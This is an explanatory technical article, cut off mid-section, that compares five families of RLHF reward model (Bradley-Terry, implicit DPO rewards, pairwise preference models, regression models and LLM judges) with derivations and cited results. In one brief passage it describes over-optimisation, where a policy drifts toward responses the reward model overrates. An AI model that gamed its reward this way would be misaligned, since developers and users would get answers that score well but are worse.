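# Reward model types in RLHF: Bradley-Terry models, implicit DPO rewards, pairwise preference models, regression models and LLM judges

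## What a reward model does and how the five families differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. For a language model, the action is a complete response to a prompt, and the reward has to measure how good that response is. RLHF gets the reward from a second model, the reward model, which developers train on a sample of human judgements and then use in place of the human judges.

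Researchers applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and to text summarization soon after. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from 2022, made it a standard stage in building chat assistants. Five families of reward model now produce the reward in quite different ways.

### Why the score has to be learned

Some tasks don't need a reward model because a simple rule can compute the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. Some language tasks are almost as simple. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a hard-coded checker can reward code based on whether it passes its tests.

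A model might give two responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Response A explains that sunlight contains every colour and that air bounces the blue part around the most, so blue light reaches your eyes from all over the sky. Response B states that the intensity of scattered light varies as the inverse fourth power of its wavelength. Both are true, and most people would pick A without hesitation, but no one can write down the rule they used in a form that also works for other prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast.

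Training samples new responses to tens of thousands of prompts, too many for people to grade by hand. The responses also change as the model does, so labels collected before the run don't cover them. A reward model has to generalise from the responses people labelled to new ones.

The other shortcut is imitation, which means collecting good answers and training the model to reproduce them. This loses information when quality comes in degrees. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, compares the two approaches on several datasets. Where people had ranked texts by quality, as with pairs of article summaries, a model trained to give the better text a higher score identified it far more reliably than a model trained to imitate it. On right-or-wrong tasks, such as writing Python functions that pass or fail their tests, the two did about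 equally well. The case for a learned score is therefore strongest for prompts that have no answer key.

### From human labels to a trained policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the pipeline they used for InstructGPT, which most later work follows. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled responses to 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank between 4 and 9 responses to each, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs. Each pair gives a comparison label, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs.

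The last stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. PPO limits how much each update can change the language model. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's responses and repeat the process.

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is the fixed starting model, here the one fine-tuned on example answers.

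Researchers usually measure how well a reward model reproduces human preferences by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it puts the preferred response first. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors who had supplied training data. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model of this kind predicts a contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor would. But it models the preferences of only some 40 people, and the paper states that these are not "human values" in any broader sense.

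Policy training does not simply maximise the score. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the set $D$, $y$ a response from the policy $\pi$, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far two distributions lie apart. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model coincide. In effect each response earns

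$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose response A scores 1.8, β is 0.1, and the policy is now twenty times as likely as the reference model to produce A. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and A's net reward is 1.5. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise its score. Implementations usually apply the reward once, at the end of the response, and spread the KL penalty over the individual tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

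The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for quality. Its training data came from models close to the starting model, so its scores for very different responses are extrapolations. Without the penalty, a policy trained to maximise the score drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, and quality falls as the score rises (over-optimisation). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution, but computing it would require summing over every possible response, so developers use an algorithm such as PPO instead.

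### Other uses of a score

A reward model can also improve answers without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Developers can use the same scores to filter training data, by generating many responses and fine-tuning on the best ones. They can also have the reward model rank pairs of new responses, which produces comparison labels for training another model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes work of each kind.

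These uses have different requirements, so a reward model can be good at one and mediocre at another. Best-of-n sampling only requires the model to rank responses to the same prompt correctly. Filtering with a single cut-off for all prompts requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Policy training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because they affect how much each response changes the policy.

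### The five families

A Bradley-Terry model reads the prompt and one response and outputs a single score through a scalar head, a linear layer on top of the language model's final internal representation. It learns from comparison labels and assumes that one response's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 1.8 and B scores 0.4, the model gives A about an 80% chance of winning.

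Implicit DPO rewards come from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on comparison labels without a separate scoring model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference model. If A has become four times as probable and B half as probable, A scores higher.

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and responses A and B as a single input and outputs the probability that A is better, such as 0.8. It doesn't have to give each response its own score.

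Regression reward models learn from ratings of single responses on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4 for helpfulness. One might predict 3.6 for response A and 1.9 for response B. A model with several scalar heads can also predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness.

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses responses by generating text. It might write that response B is accurate but that a ten-year-old could not follow the equation, then finish by choosing "A" or by grading each response.

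The five families differ in the type of label the model learns from, whether it takes one response or two as input, and whether it outputs a number, a probability or text.

| Family | Learns from | Responses read at once | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | comparison labels | one | a number |
| Implicit DPO reward | comparison labels | one | a number, from two models' probabilities |
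| Pairwise preference model | comparison labels | two | a probability |
| Regression reward model | rating labels | one | one or more numbers |
| LLM judge | comparison labels, rating labels, written judgements, or no extra training | one or two | text, from which a program extracts a grade or choice |

The type of label used in training determines what a reward model's score can mean. As Liu and colleagues explain, the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the difference between two scores, whereas regression penalises the squared difference between each score and the rater's grade, which ties the score to the rating scale. Two grades can be converted into a comparison, but the grades can't be recovered from it. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, reports that the most common practice is to reduce grades to a chosen and a rejected response, which discards the size of the gap between them. Projects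 that collect grades may not train their reward models on them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors grade responses from 1 to 7, but used the grades to evaluate finished models.

### Where the families overlap

Each of the five names describes a different feature of a reward model, so one model can fit two of them. "Regression" describes the training target, "pairwise" describes the input, and "judge" describes the form of the output.

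The clearest overlap is between DPO and Bradley-Terry models. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-probability ratio replaces the scalar head's output. Both methods make the same assumption about human preference and use the same form of loss. LLM judges overlap with the other families in their training data. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) describes a judge that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which a Bradley-Terry model would also use.

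Pairwise preference models and judges are the hardest families to tell apart, because a pairwise model can also output text, though only a single token. A developer can build such a model by showing a language model the prompt and both responses, training it to answer "A" or "B", and reading the probability it assigns to "A". A model is a judge if it writes out reasoning or applies criteria given to it in words, and a pairwise preference model if it is trained only to output the choice. The distinction matters in practice because written reasoning takes time to generate and a developer can change a judge's criteria by editing a prompt.

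This test also applies to some mixed designs. Liu and colleagues describe one model that writes a step-by-step check of a mathematical answer and then takes its score from the probability of the word "Yes", and another that writes a critique and then passes it to a scalar head. Both produce a number, but they count as judges because the number depends on what the model wrote. An off-the-shelf chat model whose instructions list the criteria also counts as a judge, even if it replies with a single letter.

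### "Preference model" and the surveys' categories

The term "preference model" can mean a model that scores a single response or one that compares two. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a preference model reads a single text and predicts one scalar score at the final token. It trains on pairs with the loss $\log(1+e^{r_{\mathrm{bad}}-r_{\mathrm{good}}})$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss in another notation. Anthropic kept this usage in 2022, and Lambert still writes "reward / preference model" for a scorer of one response. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), the "General Preference Model" scores one response against another, and swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score. Anthropic's preference models therefore belong with the Bradley-Terry family, despite the name.

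Recent surveys use fewer, broader categories, based mostly on output. *RRC* (2026) has the fewest, dividing reward models into discriminative models, which produce a scalar score directly, and generative models, which produce the reward by writing text. Zhong and colleagues add implicit rewards as a third category. In their scheme, Bradley-Terry and regression models are discriminative, LLM judges are generative, and DPO rewards are implicit. Pairwise preference models are discriminative if they have a classifier on top and generative if they use the probability of an answer token. The discriminative ones share a subgroup with models that output several scores.

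The classification of DPO rewards varies even more. Liu and colleagues put them back on the discriminative side, as an "implicit" branch, because the output is a bare number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) files them under reward shaping, a set of techniques for supplying feedback at intermediate steps. It also divides generative models into those that output token probabilities and those that write critiques. This is close to the division between pairwise models and judges, except that a model that reasons first and then reports a probability is grouped with those that output token probabilities.

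*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classifies reward models along separate dimensions rather than in a single tree. Two of these are the format of the reward (scalar, critique or implicit) and the number of responses scored together. This scheme is the closest to the three questions, but it divides the sources of reward into human and automated feedback, not comparisons and ratings. Another dimension is whether a model scores the whole answer or each step of its reasoning, which is independent of the five families. None of these schemes makes the type of label a top-level division. "Discriminative" covers both Bradley-Terry and regression models, so a result for discriminative models as a group doesn't show whether they were trained on comparisons or ratings.

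## Bradley-Terry models, which learn a score from comparisons

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items that judges had compared only two at a time. Their model gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

An item with three times its rival's strength wins three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, $r=\log p$. Substituting $p=e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

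$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1.1 means odds of three to one, and a gap of 2.2 means nine to one.

The Bradley-Terry model suits sports leagues, where teams meet in pairs and analysts want one ranking. Paul Christiano and colleagues brought it into RLHF in 2017. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), they chose it because of the Luce-Shepard choice rule from psychology, under which people pick an option with a probability proportional to its utility. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the same formula to responses to a prompt.

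### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. For one comparison label, with a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$, this means minimising

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{chosen}}}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{rejected}}}=1-\sigma(\Delta).$$

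Each update pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. The loss gradients for the two scores are equal in size, and that size is the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred.

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.9. The gap is 1.1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.75, the loss is 0.287 and the gradient weight is 0.25. If the rater had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.387 and the weight 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model disagrees with the rater, including pairs that the rater mislabeled.

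The loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so if a pair appears in the data with a single label, the best fit to that pair alone is an infinite gap. Fitting every pair with one network holds the scores down, and so does early stopping. Lambert reports that developers usually train for only one pass over the data.

### Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero

Adding 5 to both scores in the example, making them 7.0 and 5.9, doesn't change the probability, the loss or the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. An explanation of the blue sky that scores 1.5 therefore isn't necessarily a better piece of writing than a wedding toast that scores 0.5, and a response with a positive score isn't necessarily good.

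This is harmless in best-of-n sampling. It is also harmless, in principle, in policy training with a KL penalty. The exact solution of that objective is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and a constant added to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A quality cut-off that applies to all prompts has no such protection.

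Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by one constant so that the contractors' example answers averaged 0. This centres the scores overall but does not change the arbitrary offsets between prompts that training produced.

### The network that produces the score

To build the scorer, developers take a language model and replace the layer that turns its internal representation into word probabilities with a scalar head, which outputs a single number. The head normally computes the score from the representation at the last token, because the model processes text from left to right and only that representation draws on the whole prompt and response. During training, the same network scores the two responses separately and the loss compares the scores. After training, it can score a single response without a second one to compare it with.

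Splitting rankings into pairs can cause overfitting, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs. This also saved computation, because the network had to score each response only once. The reward model for the Starling chat models was instead trained on whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce formula, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses.

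### What the formula assumes about raters

Sun and colleagues give conditions under which the formula would correctly describe human choices. They assume that every response has a fixed true utility, and that each rater sees that utility plus a personal bias and picks the response with the larger total. They also assume that the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. The probability that a randomly sampled rater prefers the first response is then exactly $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$.

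The first assumption is that one number per response is enough to describe preferences. This implies that preferences are transitive. It also implies a much stricter rule, that odds multiply. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, A must beat C nine times out of ten. Real preferences may break this rule, and majority preferences can even form a cycle, which pairwise preference models can represent.

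Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, approach the question from the dataset instead of the rater. They show that the formula holds exactly when, for each pair of responses, the ratio between how often one wins and how often the other does equals a ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to each response. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing responses independently, for instance from a "good" generator and a "bad" one. The score is then

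$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more often $y$ turns up as a winner than as a loser. A dataset in which someone made each preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence. The formula could still fit such data, but nothing guarantees it.

Training produces scores even when the data don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Pairs that appear more often count for more, so changing which responses are compared can change the scores even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

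They checked this on synthetic data by distorting a set of Bradley-Terry preferences in a way that left the closest Bradley-Terry model unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, training reached nearly the same scores on the original and the distorted data, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 on the original data and 0.066 on the distorted data. More data brings the scores closer to those of the closest Bradley-Terry model, but when the preferences don't fit such a model, its predictions for individual pairs are still wrong.

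The choice of a logistic curve matters less. If the biases follow a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model, which is older than Bradley-Terry. If both curves give 75% for a certain gap, doubling the gap gives 90% under the logistic curve and 91% under the normal one, and tripling it gives 96% and 98%. Using the wrong curve mainly distorts the largest gaps. As long as each response has a single utility and larger gaps make choices more reliable, responses with higher utility have higher average win rates, and with enough data the fitted scores rank them correctly.

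The last assumption is that all raters belong to one population and differ only by chance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, gives reason to doubt this. It reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent, especially when two outputs were similar.

Some variants of the model allow for unreliable raters. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one that sets the probability to $\sigma(\gamma_u(s_i-s_j))$, where $\gamma_u$ is the reliability of rater $u$, so votes from unreliable raters count for less. This doesn't help when reliable raters have different preferences, because the formula still has only one score per response.

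### What the score means when raters disagree

When comparisons disagree, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against their opponents. This is because the gradient for a response's score is zero when its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves the ranking result for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, where each response's score can be set freely. The average win rate is called the Borda count, after an 18th-century voting rule.

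Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives each response's win rates and the Bradley-Terry scores that fit them, with A's score set to zero.

| Response | against A | against B | against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

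A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, yet B gets the highest score because nobody puts it last. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but it actually wins 40%. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrower majority loves, and its critics object that it rewards blandness. Many projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, so A would come first.

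The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. If A's supporters claimed to rank B last, A's average would stay at 60% while B's fell to 40%, and A would get the top score.

Near-duplicate responses can also change the ranking. Suppose the policy had produced four almost identical versions of A, each with a 50% chance of beating any other. B's average would fall to 52% and each version of A would average 54%, so A would overtake B even though no rater's opinion had changed. This is a realistic problem because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it depends on the developer choosing a sensible measure of closeness.

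The developer often cannot see the disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If the 80% who are better off each lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and the other 20% each gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2. But an answer that mentions the grants loses four comparisons out of five, so it gets the lower score. Ratings would preserve the size of each gain or loss, so regression on them would recover the average.

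The paper also finds that the scores rank responses in the same order as their average utilities if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same spread to every response. Outside such cases, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover that order, however many it collects. Equal scores can mean either that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these cases apart, if the developer records which comparisons came from the same person.

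Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters labelled half the data by which response was more helpful and half by which was more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave them pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The harmlessness model judged helpfulness with 49.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the combined model reached 68.2%. The experiment shows that mixing labels made under two instructions, without recording which instruction applied, produces a score that follows neither. It tested only the reward models, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot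 trained on them would produce harmful material.

Their remedy is a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context matters. In the version that predicts a mean and a variance, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. Developers can also score each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly reject. In the version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, scoring this way reduced the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach, under particular assumptions about the distributions.

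So far, each response could have its own score, but a real reward model computes all scores from shared weights. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, for linear heads on top of a frozen language model, there are datasets in which every rater prefers one response but the fitted model scores it lower than its rival. This happens because the shared weights can't fit every pair, and other pairs affect the loss more. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often.

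### Losses that use the strength of a preference

The standard loss treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. If raters also record how strong their preference is, there are two simple ways to use it. Meta put a margin $m$ inside the logistic function when it trained its Llama 2 models:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

In Lambert's example, the chosen response has a grade of 5 and the rejected one has a grade of 2, so $m=3$. With the earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.9, this margin raises the loss from 0.287 to 2.04 and the gradient weight from 0.25 to 0.87. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the team saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling.

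The other option, the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, puts the strength outside:

$$L=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

This has the same effect as repeating the comparison $m$ times. In the example, the loss becomes 0.86 and the gradient weight 0.75. The two versions differ once the model ranks the pair correctly. At a gap of 3, the gradient weight is still 0.5 with the margin inside, but has dropped to 0.14 with the factor outside. The inside margin sets a larger target gap, while the outside factor mostly determines which pairs the model fits first. A score trained with an inside margin must be corrected for that margin before it can be read as log odds.

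Both versions need a number for each preference, and raters who agree on which response is better may still use a grading scale differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace the number with another comparison. An annotator sees two preferences, such as "A over B" and "C over D", and says which is stronger. The loss then uses the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

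$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}}-\mathrm{sg}[\Delta_{\text{weak}}]\big).$$

Here sg stands for "stop gradient", an instruction to treat the weaker gap as a fixed number during the update. Without it, training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The margin now adapts as the model learns, and the two preferences can come from different prompts. Chittepu and colleagues tested this in DPO and had to cap the margin because unbounded margins made training unstable.

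### Whether the model is necessary

The classical method for fitting Bradley-Terry scores relies on many comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. Public chatbot leaderboards can easily meet this requirement. One had 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical reward dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which leaves $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Classical theory gives no reason to trust scores fitted to such data, and the classical method can't score a new response.

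A reward model learns a function from the features of a response to a score, rather than estimating each response's score separately, so each comparison also helps it score similar responses. Sports statisticians have done this since the 1970s, predicting a new team's strength from facts such as its line-up. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on fixed embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text, converges to the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows. The proof requires that the true reward vary smoothly with the embedding, that training get close to the lowest possible loss, and that few comparisons have a near-certain outcome.

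This answers a theoretical question but doesn't explain why reward models work with the amounts of data available in practice. The bound on the error shrinks as $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and $s$ depends mainly on how smooth the reward is. For $s=4$ and $d=1{,}000$, using 10,000 times as much data reduces this term by less than 4%, and the bound also contains logarithmic factors that grow with $n$. Actual reward models learn much faster, presumably because the reward depends on far fewer features than the embedding has dimensions.

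Pukdee and colleagues give a more practical account of what makes sparse comparisons informative. The true gaps between scores have to be large enough to survive errors in the estimate, and the comparisons have to determine the differences that matter for the responses the model will later score, a property they call connectivity. They trained a separate linear head on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four heads on responses from one of these, UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF produced larger gaps than SHP but had about a fifth of SHP's connectivity to the test responses, and its head was less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). The head trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2%. These results fit the theory, though four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship.

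Sun and colleagues then argue that picking the best of several responses doesn't require a Bradley-Terry model. The score only has to put the responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, so any increasing transformation of the true reward works. This permits a simpler method, which labels each response 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, ignores the pairings, and trains any standard classifier to predict the label. The classifier's log odds serve as the reward.

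This classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, which is its Borda count. For a single prompt with unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry fit puts responses in the same order. Switching to a classifier therefore doesn't solve the problems with disagreement among raters. Any difference in performance must come from how the methods handle limited and noisy data.

The paper compares Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets. An existing reward model replaced the human raters, labeling the data with controlled amounts of error. It also scored the response that each trained model picked out of 500. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as errors increased. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels probably contain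 more errors than that. If independent mistakes caused all the disagreement among the InstructGPT contractors, each of them was wrong about 16% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also tested pairs whose responses answer different prompts. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. They show that pairing responses across prompts widens the average gap in quality, and so raises the share of correct labels, if the quality of responses to each prompt follows a symmetric distribution with a single peak. In their experiments, reward models trained on these pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the same-prompt responses were close in quality, and randomly sampled pairs were about that close. The gain mostly disappeared when each same-prompt pair consisted of the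 best and worst of ten responses.

Comparisons across prompts would also put the scores for different prompts on a shared scale, with a single arbitrary zero. But the simulated rater makes these comparisons look easier than they are, because it is a reward model that scores every response and so can compare any two. A person asked whether an explanation of the sky is better than a wedding toast may have no settled opinion, or may favour the response to the easier prompt. The experiments can't show whether human labels would be less noisy for comparisons across prompts than for comparisons within one prompt.

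These results undermine the usual justification for Bradley-Terry more than the model itself. Developers don't need to believe that people choose according to the Luce-Shepard rule, because the loss produces a usable ranking under much weaker assumptions. The criticism does extend to the model in best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the responses matters and a classifier may well order them better when labels are noisy.

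In policy training, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and β is 1. Scores of 2.0 and 0.9 make the first response about 3 times as likely as the second under the optimal policy. Scores of 6.0 and 2.7 keep the same order but make it about 27 times as likely. A developer can undo a uniform stretch like this by raising β, but no single β can undo a transformation that stretches some gaps and squeezes others. Order consistency allows such transformations, and the experiments would not have revealed them because they evaluated every model by its best-of-500 choices. If the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, the gaps are fixed as well as the order. With β at 1, the optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one by the odds that raters prefer it.

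## Implicit DPO rewards, read from a policy's probabilities

A score, a reference model and a value of β determine an optimal policy. Conversely, given a policy, its reference model and β, one can compute a score for which that policy would be optimal. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) relies on this, so the policy it trains also provides a score for any response.

### From the optimal policy back to the reward

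Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. The optimal policy given earlier, with its scaling factor written out, is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$, the partition function, is the total that makes the probabilities in $\pi^\star$ add up to one. Taking logarithms in the first equation and solving for the reward gives

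$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Putting this expression into the objective in place of $r$ leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is optimal.

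In the earlier example, two responses have scores of 2.0 and 0.9, β is 1 and the reference model gives them equal probabilities. If these were the only possible responses, $Z$ would be 4.92 and the optimal policy would give them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The logarithms of the ratios 0.75/0.5 and 0.25/0.5 are 0.41 and −0.69. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.59, to each logarithm recovers the original scores of 2.0 and 0.9.

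For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of just 100 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^\star$ and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

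$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The implicit reward is the quantity that appears twice in this loss,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ can be dropped without loss of generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function differs by only a prompt-dependent amount from exactly one reward function of this form, the one with $Z(x)=1$.

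An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has an arbitrary zero for each prompt, whereas the implicit reward of a response is zero when the policy and the reference model assign it the same probability. Scores still aren't comparable across prompts, because the zero depends on the reference model's behavior on each prompt. A mediocre answer to a question the reference model answers badly can outscore a good answer to one it answers well.

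### The margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely

To score a response, a developer runs it through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, subtracts and multiplies by β. With β at 0.1, a pair might look like this:

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −42 | 0.8 |
| Rejected | −55 | −60 | −0.5 |

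The margin is 1.3, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.3)=0.79$. The loss is 0.24.

The gradient is multiplied by β and by the usual Bradley-Terry weight, which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order (here 0.21). Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

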